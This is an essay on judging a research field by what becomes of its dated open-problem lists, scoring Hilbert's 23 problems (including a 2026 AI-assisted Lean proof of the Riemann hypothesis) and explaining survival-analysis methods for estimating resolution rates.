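# Judging a research field by what becomes of its open problems

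## Why a field's open questions can show whether it is advancing

A problem list is a dated, published set of questions that its authors thought open and important. The date lets a reader check decades later what became of each question. The best known list is the set of 23 problems that the German mathematician David Hilbert drew up for an international congress in Paris in August 1900. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed the questions now called the Erdős problems over a long career in the 20th century. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) puts their number in the thousands. Philosophers have no official list, but Bertrand Russell's introductory book *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) can stand in for one, since it sets out what one leading philosopher took to be the central questions.

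Outsiders have few good measures of whether a field is advancing. The number of papers mostly shows how busy people are. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) points out that professional output in philosophy has grown for a long time without the convergence one might have hoped for. What becomes of old questions seems to be a better guide, and people already use it. To assess whether AI had sped up mathematics, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked at the rate at which mathematicians solve problems from existing lists. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), it acknowledged that this is "a crude metric". The same measure is available for AI alignment, a much younger field, because its researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, have published lists of open problems since the mid-2010s.

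### Hilbert's argument

Hilbert began his lecture *Mathematical Problems* (translated into English by Mary Winston Newson, 1902) by claiming that a branch of science is alive as long as it "offers an abundance of problems", and that a lack of them "foreshadows extinction". He argued that people who attack a definite problem find new techniques and points of view along the way, whereas those who look for methods without a problem in mind mostly look in vain.

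He supports this with three examples. Johann Bernoulli challenged his contemporaries to find the curve down which a body slides fastest from one point to another. The calculus of variations, the branch of mathematics used to find the best curve or surface for a given purpose, grew out of this and similar problems. Fermat had asserted that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Ernst Kummer's attempts to prove this seemingly minor claim led him to "ideal numbers", and a generalisation of that work was central to number theory by 1900. Henri Poincaré's work on how three bodies move under one another's gravity gave astronomers methods they later used in practice.

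In the second and third cases, a count of solved problems would have missed the advances that Hilbert admired. Kummer did not prove Fermat's assertion, which was still open when Hilbert spoke, and Poincaré only came nearer to solving his problem.

According to Hilbert, the oldest problems in mathematics came from experience, such as measuring and counting. He held that once a branch has had some success, mathematicians find new problems by generalising and recombining its ideas, and the outside world occasionally raises others. He therefore thought that problems would never run out, and expected each solved problem to lead to many more.

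Hilbert also said that a good problem should be clear enough to explain to the first person one meets in the street, and difficult enough to attract people without being so inaccessible that every attempt fails. It should also be a "guide post" towards truths that lie beyond it. Clarity makes a problem easier to score as well as more attractive, because outsiders often cannot tell whether someone has answered a vague question. The guide-post criterion is much harder to apply. Hilbert conceded that one often cannot judge a problem's value in advance, because it depends on what science eventually gains from it. A count that gives every problem on a list the same weight ignores these differences in value.

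### Answered or not, replaced or not

Having many open problems is not enough to show that a field is advancing. Philosophy has always had many problems, and the usual complaint is that they are always the same ones. Hilbert said at the start of his lecture that every age has its own problems, which the next age "either solves or casts aside as profitless and replaces by new ones". This suggests a sharper claim that can be tested against a list of open problems: a healthy field answers its central questions and replaces them, while a stagnant field keeps the same questions open.

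The claim joins two things that can come apart, so there are four combinations to consider.

The problem of perpetual motion was first replaced by another question and then answered through it. After many failures to build a machine that would run for ever, investigators asked instead how the forces of nature must be related if such a machine is impossible. Hilbert recalls that this new question led to the law of conservation of energy, which explained why the machines had failed.

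Researchers can also answer a field's main question and find that little follows. Algebraists of the 19th century studied invariants, which are expressions such as b² − 4ac that keep their value when one changes the variables of a polynomial in certain ways. They wanted to know whether a finite set of basic invariants always generates all the rest, and they worked case by case. Around 1890 Hilbert proved finiteness for the kinds of case they cared about, using a general argument that avoided the calculations, and people soon left the subject. The theory "died as a separate discipline", according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *David Hilbert* (2008). The same entry rejects the legend that he had solved all its problems, because the fully general problem remained unsolved. But his more general approach made the old questions look minor. The theorem he proved on the way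 became fundamental far outside the theory of invariants, so nobody need regret that the subject ended.

In the third combination, nobody answers the question, and a different one replaces it. Philosophers before Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, had argued that infinite collections are impossible, although space and time seem to be infinite in extent and infinitely divisible. Immanuel Kant concluded from this conflict that space and time must be merely subjective. As Russell tells it, Cantor and other mathematicians then showed that infinite collections involve no contradiction. It seems more accurate to say that Cantor removed the reason for asking Kant's question than that he answered it. Mathematicians meanwhile described many possible kinds of space, so people could ask which of them is ours, a question that observation can partly decide.

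New tools can also cause turnover in a field. In *Open problems, open mathematics*, the mathematician Auffinger (2026) says he learned from talking to biologists that techniques such as CRISPR gene editing make whole fields change, emerge and die within years. Such fast turnover can happen whether a field answers many of its questions or very few, so by itself it is weak evidence of health.

Finally, some questions have been neither answered nor replaced. In "The Value of Philosophy", the last chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell asks whether the universe has any unity of plan or purpose, and whether good and evil matter to the universe or only to human beings. He thought such questions insoluble unless the human intellect changes greatly, but he did not think this was a reason to stop asking them, because he believed much of philosophy's value lies in its uncertainty. Anyone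 who accepts that view will object that judging philosophy by its unanswered questions assumes an aim it should not have. The objection has some force, but it does not apply to philosophers who hope for answers, and it is hard to extend to a field whose work people need for practical purposes.

### The six fates of a problem

The fate of a problem is what has become of it by some later date. There are six possible fates, because scoring problems only as answered or unanswered is too coarse.

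| Fate | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | Nearly all specialists accept an answer. A disproof counts, and so does a proof that no answer of the wanted kind exists. | Constructing a square equal in area to a given circle with ruler and compass, which is impossible |
| Contested | There is a result, but specialists disagree whether it answers the question as posed. | The continuum hypothesis, about the sizes of infinite sets, which the usual axioms can neither prove nor refute |
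| Dissolved | Specialists gave the question up because it turned out to be ill-posed or to rest on a false assumption. | Kant's puzzle about infinite space |
| Moved | Another field took the question over and now works on it under its own name. | The workings of the human mind, once part of philosophy and now of psychology |
| Dropped | Nobody works on the question any more, though nobody answered it. | Problems left over in the theory of invariants when its researchers went elsewhere |
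| Open | People still work on the question and have no accepted answer. | Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes |

Mathematicians count a proof of impossibility as a solution. Hilbert described the ancient problem of squaring the circle as having found a fully satisfactory solution, although in a different sense from the one first intended. A disproof is an even clearer example. In 1946 Erdős conjectured how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and an OpenAI model settled the conjecture in May 2026 by producing a counterexample.

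Hilbert went further and held that every definite mathematical problem can be settled, either by an answer or by a proof of impossibility. Glasman (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme*, recounts how this conviction failed. In September 1930 Kurt Gödel announced a proof that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. This matters for scoring a field because a problem may stay open, or end up contested, for reasons unrelated to the energy or talent of the people working on it.

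When a problem is classed as "moved", it can be unclear which field deserves credit for solving it. Russell observed in *The Value of Philosophy* that once definite knowledge of a subject becomes possible, people stop calling the subject philosophy. Astronomy and psychology both left philosophy this way, while the questions that still lacked definite answers stayed. A field that loses its answerable questions to other fields will look worse than it is to anyone who examines only the questions that remain. But the original field may not deserve credit for what others went on to find. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), doubts that philosophy as people now understand it can claim the achievements of physics, since the word once covered a different and broader field. Counting moved problems separately allows for either view.

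Dropped problems are easy to confuse with open ones, since neither have been answered. A problem is open if people are still trying to solve it, and checking this requires looking for recent work on it. A lack of recent work might mean that the problem is too hard for present methods, that it was never worth much, or only that fashion changed.

### Why the list has to be an old one

Chalmers judges a field's progress by how many of the questions that were big at the start of a period have since been answered. Counting answers to the questions its members consider big today would give the wrong result for nearly every field. As Chalmers observes, disagreement about the answer is a large part of what makes a question big, so today's big questions are open almost by definition.

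Suppose two fields each had twenty central questions open in 1900. By 2000, the first has solved fifteen of them and taken up fifteen new ones, while the second has solved none. Each field still has twenty open questions, so the two look equally stuck if we compare only their current lists. We can see the difference by checking how many of the questions from 1900 each field has solved.

Real lists omit successes in the same way. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics until 20 November 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic resolved it that day, working with the company's Claude models. A mathematician who compiles a list of open problems in December 2026 will leave it out, so anyone who scores that list will miss one of the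 largest results in the field's history.

The rule works for forecasts too. *How much has discovery accelerated?* quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki as an extreme voice. He predicted in August 2026 that about 99% of current questions in mathematics would have solutions by the end of the year. He allowed that people would ask new ones, but said his prediction covered only the present set. That limit makes the prediction checkable. If new questions counted too, they would refill the stock of open problems and nobody could say whether he had been right.

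An old list of problems is biased by the views of whoever chose them. Glasman reads Hilbert's lecture as both a report on the state of mathematics in 1900 and a leading mathematician's programme for how it should develop. A famous list also draws researchers to its problems, which may then be solved sooner than equally hard problems that nobody listed. Chalmers's definition partly corrects for these biases by counting a question as big if members of the field would have called it big at the time. He also suggests averaging over many periods. However, few surveys record what past researchers considered big, so in practice one mostly has to use the lists that prominent people happened to write down.

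### The steps of the check

1. **Fix a dated list.** The entries must stay as they were, and each needs a known starting date. METR ran into trouble here with the Open Problems Project, a list of 78 problems in computational geometry to which maintainers added entries over time. Without the dates of those additions, it could not compute a clean rate for a fixed group of problems.

2. **Give every entry one of the six fates, as of a stated day.** It helps to score twice. Strict scoring counts only undisputed solutions, and lenient scoring counts contested ones as well. The gap between the two scores shows how much depends on the scorer's judgement.

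3. **Compute a rate.** The resolution rate is the share of the list's open problems that researchers solve per year. Problems that are still open on the day of the count belong in the calculation, although only a minimum waiting time is known for them. Someone who averages the waiting times of solved problems alone will make any field look faster than it is.

4. **Look for replacements.** This means comparing the old list with a later one from the same field and asking which new entries are successor questions, that is, questions that arise from the answer to an older question on the same topic. Mathematics is now putting Hilbert's belief in an inexhaustible supply to an unusually hard test, with dozens of open problems solved by AI, or with heavy help from it, in a few months. Auffinger expects the same tools to lead mathematicians to new questions, which is so far a hope more than a finding.

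5. **Ask whether the surviving questions are really the same.** A topic can keep its name while the question under it changes. An essay on the blog of Oxford University Press (2018) gives the philosophy of history as an example. Philosophers still discuss history, but the interesting questions are now quite different, and some concern what sort of thing a historical entity is, much as others ask about the social construction of race and gender. A scorer who matched the two periods by topic would record one old problem, still open. To find out whether that is right, one has to put the two questions side by side in their original wording and ask whether an answer to the first would also have answered the second.

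## Deciding which problems count as solved, tried on Hilbert's list

Hilbert's list is a good first test of the six fates because it is more than a century old and mathematicians agree more than most scholars do about what counts as an answer, though they still disagree about a quarter of the entries.

The table gives verdicts as of 5 December 2026. An entry with several parts counts as solved only if every part has an accepted answer. The table adds two verdicts to the six fates. "Split" is for the 8th problem, which has one part solved and another still open. "Too vague" is for entries where no result could count as a full answer. Several entries mention a number field, which is the system of numbers formed by adding roots of a polynomial to the ordinary fractions.

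| No. | Question in brief | Fate | Year | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is any infinite set larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers? | Contested | 1940, 1963 | Gödel and Cohen proved that the usual axioms cannot decide it |
| 2 | Are the axioms of arithmetic consistent? | Contested | 1931, 1936 | Gödel ruled out a proof within arithmetic; Gentzen gave one that assumes more |
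| 3 | Can one always cut up a polyhedron and reassemble it into any other of equal volume? | Solved | 1900 | No (Dehn) |
| 4 | In which geometries are straight lines the shortest paths? | Too vague | – | The wording leaves open what a complete answer would be |
| 5 | Are continuous groups of transformations automatically smooth? | Contested | 1953 | Yes on the usual reading (Gleason); open on a broader one |
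| 6 | Find axioms for the mathematical parts of physics | Contested | 1933, 2025 | Kolmogorov did this for probability; the rest is in dispute |
| 7 | Are numbers such as 2 to the power √2 transcendental, that is, not roots of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients? | Solved | 1934 | Yes (Gelfond, Schneider) |
| 8 | The Riemann hypothesis, Goldbach's conjecture and other questions about primes | Split | 2026 | Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis; Goldbach's conjecture is open |
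| 9 | Find the most general reciprocity law in any number field | Open | – | Artin's law covers an important special case |
| 10 | Find a procedure that tells whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions | Solved | 1970 | No such procedure exists (Matiyasevich) |
| 11 | Develop the theory of quadratic equations over any number field | Solved | 1924 | Hasse gave a general theory |
| 12 | Extend a theorem of Kronecker and Weber from the fractions to any number field | Open | – | Mathematicians have done it only for special fields |
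| 13 | Prove that functions of two variables cannot solve the general equation of the 7th degree | Contested | 1957 | False for continuous functions (Kolmogorov, Arnold); open for algebraic ones |
| 14 | Do certain systems of functions always have a finite set of generators? | Solved | 1958 | No (Nagata) |
| 15 | Give Schubert's method of counting geometric figures a rigorous foundation | Contested | 1987–2020 | Duan and Zhao hold that the work is complete; others do not |
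| 16 | How can the ovals of an algebraic curve lie, and how many isolated repeating orbits can a polynomial system in the plane have? | Open | – | The first part is open even for curves of degree 8; the second has no known bound |
| 17 | Can one write every rational function that is never negative using sums of squares? | Solved | 1927 | Yes (Artin) |
| 18 | Symmetry groups of space, unusual tilings and the densest packing of spheres | Solved | 1910, 1928, 1998 | Bieberbach, Reinhardt and Hales each settled one part |
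| 19 | Do regular problems in the calculus of variations always have analytic (very smooth) solutions? | Solved | 1957 | Yes (De Giorgi, Nash) |
| 20 | Do all variational problems with suitable boundary conditions have solutions? | Open | – | Answers exist for some cases only |
| 21 | Does a Fuchsian differential equation exist for every monodromy group? | Solved | 1908, 1989 | Yes in a looser form (Plemelj), no in the stricter one (Bolibrukh) |
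| 22 | Express analytic relations through automorphic functions | Open | – | The general case is open |
| 23 | Develop the calculus of variations further | Too vague | – | The task has no end point |

No problem on the list counts as dissolved, moved or dropped. The list's fame is probably part of the reason, since few people abandon a question that carries rewards like the Fields Medal Paul Cohen received for his work on the 1st problem.

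### From verdicts to a score

Of Hilbert's 23 problems, nine are solved (the 3rd, 7th, 10th, 11th, 14th, 17th, 18th, 19th and 21st), six are contested, one is split, five are open and two are too vague. The strict score is 9 out of 23, or 39%. The lenient score, which also counts the six contested problems, is 15 out of 23, or 65%. Excluding the two vague problems raises the lenient score to 15 out of 21, or 71%.

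Whether to leave out the vague entries depends on what one wants to know. Someone measuring how good mathematicians are at answering questions has no reason to penalise them for entries that were never definite questions, but someone tracing what became of Hilbert's list should keep all 23. If entries can be left out, a scorer who already knows the outcomes could improve any field's score by calling its failures vague. It seems safest to judge vagueness from the original wording alone and to give the score both with and without the vague entries.

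In 2014 Chalmers counted about ten problems as solved and seven as partly solved, or 43% of the list, rising to 74% with the partial solutions. Each of his groups has one more problem than the matching group here. Counting the 5th problem as solved, on the reading most experts prefer, would raise the nine solved problems here to ten. "Partly solved" is also a different category from "contested". Mathematicians have solved special cases of the 12th problem, for example, but nobody disputes that the problem as a whole is open. On such a short list each problem is worth more than four percentage points, so a difference of one or two problems means little.

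The scores also depend on whether we count entries or questions. The 6th and 16th problems each contain two separate questions, and the 8th and 18th each contain three. Counting questions gives 29, of which 13 are solved, 7 contested, 7 open and 2 too vague. The strict score rises to 45% and the lenient one to 69%.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would leave the strict score by entries at 39%, because the same entry includes Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open. It would raise the strict score by questions from 41% to 45%, the same increase as answering any minor question on the list.

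### When a proof of impossibility is an answer

The 10th problem concerns equations such as x² − 2y² = 1, which has the whole-number solution x = 3, y = 2, and x² + y² = 3, which has none. Hilbert asked for a process that would determine, in a finite number of operations, whether any such polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. Trying numbers one after another will find a solution if there is one, but the search never ends if there is none.

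Proving that no such process exists required an exact definition of a process, which Alan Turing and others supplied in the 1930s. Turing also proved that no process can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, much of it by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that for any program one can write down a polynomial equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program stops. A process for deciding whether such equations have solutions would therefore also determine which programs stop, which Turing had proved impossible.

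Hilbert had expected a procedure, but specialists accept the negative result as a full solution. They disagree about whether the 1st problem is solved, although it also ended in an impossibility proof. Cantor had shown that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, and the continuum hypothesis is that no set has a size in between. In 1940 Gödel described a universe of sets that satisfies the usual axioms and in which the hypothesis is true. In 1963 Cohen showed how to construct others in which it is false. So if the axioms are consistent, they neither prove nor refute the hypothesis.

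Some specialists think that this is all there is to know. Others think that the usual axioms describe sets incompletely and that better ones might settle the question. The search for better axioms has not settled it so far, because mathematicians have found some that make the hypothesis true and others that make it false.

The two problems differ in what Hilbert asked for. In the 10th he wanted a procedure of a certain kind, and none exists. The ancient problem of squaring the circle was similar, since it required using only ruler and compass. In the 1st he wanted to know whether a statement about sets is true, and he did not restrict anyone to particular axioms. He could not have meant the axioms Gödel and Cohen used, because nobody had written them down in 1900. A proof of impossibility seems to close a question when it rules out what was asked for, but people can reasonably go on asking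 if it rules out only one way of finding the answer.

The 2nd problem is harder to place by that test. Hilbert wanted a proof that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction. Gödel's work of 1931 implies that nobody can give such a proof within arithmetic itself, if arithmetic is consistent. But in 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved consistency by assuming slightly more. He ranked formal proofs using ordinals, which continue the counting numbers beyond infinity. He showed that one could turn any proof of a contradiction into another of lower rank, and repeat this without end. His extra assumption was that every descending sequence of these ordinals, up to one called ε₀, must stop, so there can be no proof of a contradiction.

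Most logicians accept Gentzen's argument but dispute whether it is the kind of proof Hilbert wanted, because his programme required strictly finite methods and Gentzen's assumption goes beyond them. One specialist can therefore count the problem as solved because arithmetic is consistent, another because the proof Hilbert wanted is impossible, and a third can say that neither result settles it. Under lenient scoring, the problem counts as one success in all three cases. Counting both the 1st and the 2nd problem as solved would raise the strict score from 39% to 48%.

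### Problems with more than one reading

The 21st problem had an accepted answer for 81 years before someone found that the answer did not cover everything Hilbert had asked. The problem concerns linear differential equations with singular points, where the coefficients become infinite. Following the solutions once around such a point turns them into combinations of one another, and the monodromy group describes these combinations. Hilbert asked whether, for any choice of singular points and monodromy group, there is an equation of the Fuchsian class that has them.

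In 1908 Josip Plemelj proved that a suitable system of equations always exists, and mathematicians considered the problem solved. But the system his result guarantees may belong to a somewhat wider class than the strictly Fuchsian systems, and in 1989 Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample for the strict version. The problem still counts as solved because specialists now accept an answer to each version. Someone scoring the list in 1950 would also have marked it solved, but would have recorded the wrong answer for the strict version.

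The 5th and 13th problems count as contested because one reading of each is still open. The 5th is about continuous groups, which are families of transformations, such as the rotations of a sphere, that one can combine, undo and vary gradually. Sophus Lie assumed in his theory of these groups that the functions describing them are differentiable, and Hilbert asked whether that assumption was necessary. Andrew Gleason's work in the early 1950s led to the answer that it is unnecessary if the group itself looks locally like ordinary space. On a broader reading, Hilbert was asking about any continuous group that acts on such a space. Nobody has proved that version, which is called the Hilbert–Smith conjecture.

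The wording of Hilbert's 13th problem seems to differ from what he meant to ask. When the general seventh-degree equation is simplified as far as possible, its solutions depend on three quantities. Hilbert asked for a proof that no combination of continuous functions of two variables can produce these solutions. In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold disproved this by showing that every continuous function of several variables can be built from addition and continuous functions of a single variable.

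Some mathematicians reply that Hilbert was interested in algebraic functions, those defined by polynomial equations, and one of his later papers supports this reading. The problem is still open for algebraic functions, so whether it counts as solved in 1957 depends on whether a scorer goes by Hilbert's wording or his intention. The wording is easier for others to check, but if a result misses what the author was after, counting it as a success tells us little about whether the field has advanced.

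Physics has changed since Hilbert posed his 6th problem. He asked in its heading for a mathematical treatment of the axioms of physics, and later explained that he had two things in mind. One was a set of axioms for probability, which Kolmogorov provided in 1933. The other was a rigorous account of how the laws for fluids and other continuous matter follow from the behaviour of atoms. In March 2025 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma published a derivation for a gas. They start with particles that obey Newton's laws and derive Boltzmann's equation, which describes how the particles are distributed in position and velocity. From that they derive the equations of fluid motion.

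If the problem concerns only the physics of 1900, the 2025 paper may well complete it. But atoms obey quantum mechanics, the theory of continuous matter on the largest scales is now general relativity, and nobody has unified the two. A physicist who reads the heading as a request for the axioms of current physics will therefore say that the problem is further from a solution than it seemed in 1900. The 2025 paper adds to the case for a solution but does not settle this disagreement, so the entry stays contested.

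### A checked proof that few people understand

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. The function is zero at the negative even numbers. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part ½. If he was right, the number of primes up to x never differs from the standard estimate by much more than the square root of x.

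The proof that Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, with only a four-page note in ordinary text. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that his attempts to get a readable version from Claude had run to over 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called that number a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages.

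In the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement published the next day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. They had checked four things:

- Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly the statement in Mathlib.
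- Several proof checkers, some of them written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the whole argument.

Anyone who distrusts one checker can use another. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the number theorist Rubinstein (2026) describes his own check of all 175,187 files. He found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The formal statement used in the third check was already public. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, report adding it to Mathlib as part of a larger project on such functions. If Alpöge had written the statement himself, the check would have meant little, because he could have proved something subtly weaker than the hypothesis. Very few of the problems from 1900 have had such a fixed wording, and there was no dispute over this one's meaning like the one over what Hilbert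 meant by the 13th.

Few people, if any, yet understand the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of AI models, but it derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other hypotheses that it leaves unproved. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but it still lacks one of the necessary bounds. Unlike these explanations, the Lean proof has no gaps.

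The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. They think proof is special because a reader can in principle go through it and see that the theorem is true, without taking anyone's word for it. On this view, the field has very good testimony that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but does not yet have a proof in the full sense.

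The objection raises a serious point about what mathematicians want from a proof, but it is a weaker reason to leave the question open. De Toffoli and Duede point out that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, and the 21st problem shows that a whole community can misjudge what it has proved. Specialists have accepted the proof that Alpöge announced, though hardly anyone can read it, and readability doesn't guarantee acceptance. IANS (2026) reported that on the day of the announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo of Stanford put forward a proof of the generalised hypothesis written without AI. Mathematicians found problems in the draft, and his colleague Ravi Vakil said that Masullo would have to resolve them before others could accept it.

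Hilbert's list also includes a precedent, the question of the densest packing of spheres, which is part of the 18th problem. Thomas Hales's 1998 proof relied on computer calculations too long for a person to check by hand. A later project verified the whole proof by machine, and mathematicians count the question as solved.

The Riemann hypothesis therefore counts as solved too, since specialists accept the answer. Many published theorems assume it, and those that need only the versions Alpöge proved now hold without that assumption. The proof has not yet served as one of Hilbert's "guide posts". The last part of the 8th problem asks mathematicians to extend results about primes to other number fields. On a demanding reading, this includes a further version of the Riemann hypothesis, which is still open in general. People who understood the new argument could judge how far it carries over.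 Experts reached that understanding sooner for the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can lie. AI proved it in October, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had already unpacked the proof.

The delay may be short for the full hypothesis as well. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Still, the word "solved" carries less information now than it did in 1970, when Matiyasevich finished the 10th problem and an accepted solution meant that some specialists had followed the argument. Resolution rates before and after 2026 will therefore measure somewhat different achievements. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett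 also quotes, wants mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first to a proof and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing proofs. A scorer could follow him by recording two dates for each problem, one for the accepted answer and one for an explanation that specialists can use.

### Precise wording and fruitful questions

The 3rd problem was the first on the list to be solved, and its wording helped. Hilbert asked whether there are two polyhedra of equal volume that cannot be cut into matching pieces. In 1900, his student Max Dehn found a quantity, calculated from the lengths of a polyhedron's edges and the angles between its faces, that stays the same however one cuts and reassembles the pieces. A cube and a regular tetrahedron of the same volume have different values, so neither can be cut up and reassembled into the other. Nobody has since had to ask whether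 Dehn's result answered the question Hilbert posed.

The 4th problem, also about geometry, asks for the construction and study of geometries in which straight lines are the shortest paths. Mathematicians have found many, but the wording doesn't define what would count as a complete solution. The 23rd is deliberately vague. Hilbert preferred definite problems, but he ended with a general one to draw attention to the calculus of variations, which he thought people undervalued. Mathematicians have developed the subject a great deal since 1900, so the entry arguably achieved his aim, although no scorer can mark it as solved.

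Hilbert may have underrated loosely worded problems. His 9th problem starts from the law of quadratic reciprocity. For two odd primes p and q, the law gives a simple connection between whether some square leaves the same remainder as p when divided by q and whether the same is true with p and q exchanged. Hilbert wanted the most general law of this kind for any number field, but did not say how general it had to be. In the 1920s, Emil Artin found one that covers all "abelian" extensions, which are larger fields whose symmetries give the same result in whatever order they are applied. It became a central theorem of class field theory.

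Most number theorists today would say the remaining, non-abelian part of Hilbert's 9th problem is about the Langlands programme, a large network of conjectures that connects number theory with other parts of mathematics. Much of the programme is unproved, so the 9th problem stays open and adds nothing to the strict or lenient score, while the 3rd problem adds a full point to both.

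## Measuring how fast problems are solved

The scores of 39% and 65% for Hilbert's list mean little unless the reader knows that mathematicians have had 126 years to work on it. A list from 2016 has had ten years, so it could score far lower even if researchers were solving its problems faster. To compare lists of different ages, we need the resolution rate, but the problems still open on the day of the count, which statisticians call censored, make it harder to calculate.

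### Why averaging the solved problems misleads

Averaging the waiting times of only the solved problems underestimates how long problems take to solve. If a field solves 1% of its remaining problems every year, a problem waits 100 years on average. Starting with 100 problems, the field solves about 39 in the first 50 years. Those 39 waited only about 23 years on average, because any problem that takes more than 50 years is still open.

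A field that is ten times slower would solve 0.1% of its remaining problems every year. After 50 years it would have solved about 5 of its 100 problems, and those 5 would have waited about 25 years on average. That is nearly the same as the faster field's average, because both averages mostly reflect the choice to count after 50 years.

Published research has the same weakness. In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that knowledge grows at a steady pace even though the number of papers grows exponentially. Their main evidence comes from citation networks, but they also measured how long each of 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 had been open. These times had not changed significantly over the period, which they took as further support.

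But the age of the conjectures people prove in a given year depends largely on the age of the conjectures available to prove. If mathematicians suddenly became twice as fast, they would at first prove twice as many conjectures of about the same age as before, and the average waiting time would barely change. It can even rise when mathematicians get faster. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years when Alpöge and Claude proved it, and Erdős's conjecture about unit distances had been open for 80 years when OpenAI's model disproved it. Such results would raise the average waiting time for 2026 and make progress that year look slow.

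### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they study how long patients survive and many of the patients are still alive when the study ends. In 1958 the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method that makes use of these incomplete records. For a problem list, it estimates S(t), the share of problems that are still open t years after someone posed them:

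S(t) = ∏ (1 − d/n)

The symbol ∏ means a product, with one factor for each waiting time, up to t, at which somebody solved a problem. In each factor, d is the number of problems solved after exactly that wait, and n is the number known to have stayed open until then.

Here are six invented problems, with a count made in 2020:

| Problem | Posed | Solved | Waiting time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
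| A | 1900 | 1910 | 10 |
| B | 1990 | – | at least 30 |
| C | 1920 | 1960 | 40 |
| D | 1960 | – | at least 60 |
| E | 1900 | 1980 | 80 |
| F | 1900 | – | at least 120 |

Three of the problems have solutions, so the calculation has three factors:

| Waiting time | Known to be open until then (n) | Solved (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.83 |
| 40 years | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.63 |
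| 80 years | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.31 |

The method counts a censored problem, such as B, towards n only for as long as the problem is known to have stayed open. B counts at 10 years because it was still open then, but not at 40 years, because it was only 30 years old in 2020 and nobody could say whether it would stay open for another ten.

The estimated share of problems still open first falls below one half at 80 years, so that is the estimated half-life. Averaging the times for only the three solved problems would have given 43 years. Treating the open problems as if they had been solved on the day of the count would raise the average to 57 years, which is still too short.

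The estimate becomes less reliable as the waiting time grows. The last step rests on only two problems, and solving one of them cut the estimate in half. The method also assumes that young problems, as they age, will be solved at the same rate as older ones were. If mathematicians in 1990 posed harder questions than those in 1900, the early record of the older problems is a poor guide to how long B will stay open.

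### A constant rate and its half-life

With few data it is common to assume that the resolution rate stays the same. If λ is the rate per year, the share of problems still open after t years is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

and the half-life is ln 2 / λ, or about 0.69 divided by the rate. The average waiting time is 1/λ, which is longer than the half-life because a few problems take a very long time.

The estimated rate is the number of solved problems divided by the total years that all the problems, solved or not, have spent open. The six invented problems spent 10 + 30 + 40 + 60 + 80 + 120 = 340 years open, and three were solved. The rate is therefore 3/340, or 0.9% a year, which gives a half-life of about 79 years. This is very close to the Kaplan–Meier estimate, though with six problems the agreement is partly luck.

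If problems are solved at a constant rate, a conjecture that has been open for 200 years is as likely to be solved next year as one posed last week. This seems wrong for most individual problems, but a constant rate could still be roughly right for a whole list if two tendencies cancel out. The easier problems are solved first, which slows the rate down, while researchers become more numerous and better equipped, which speeds it up.

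### Three estimates for mathematics

At least three groups have tried to estimate how quickly mathematicians resolve conjectures, and two of them used their estimates to forecast when someone would settle P versus NP. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Stephen Cook posed it in 1971, and it is still open.

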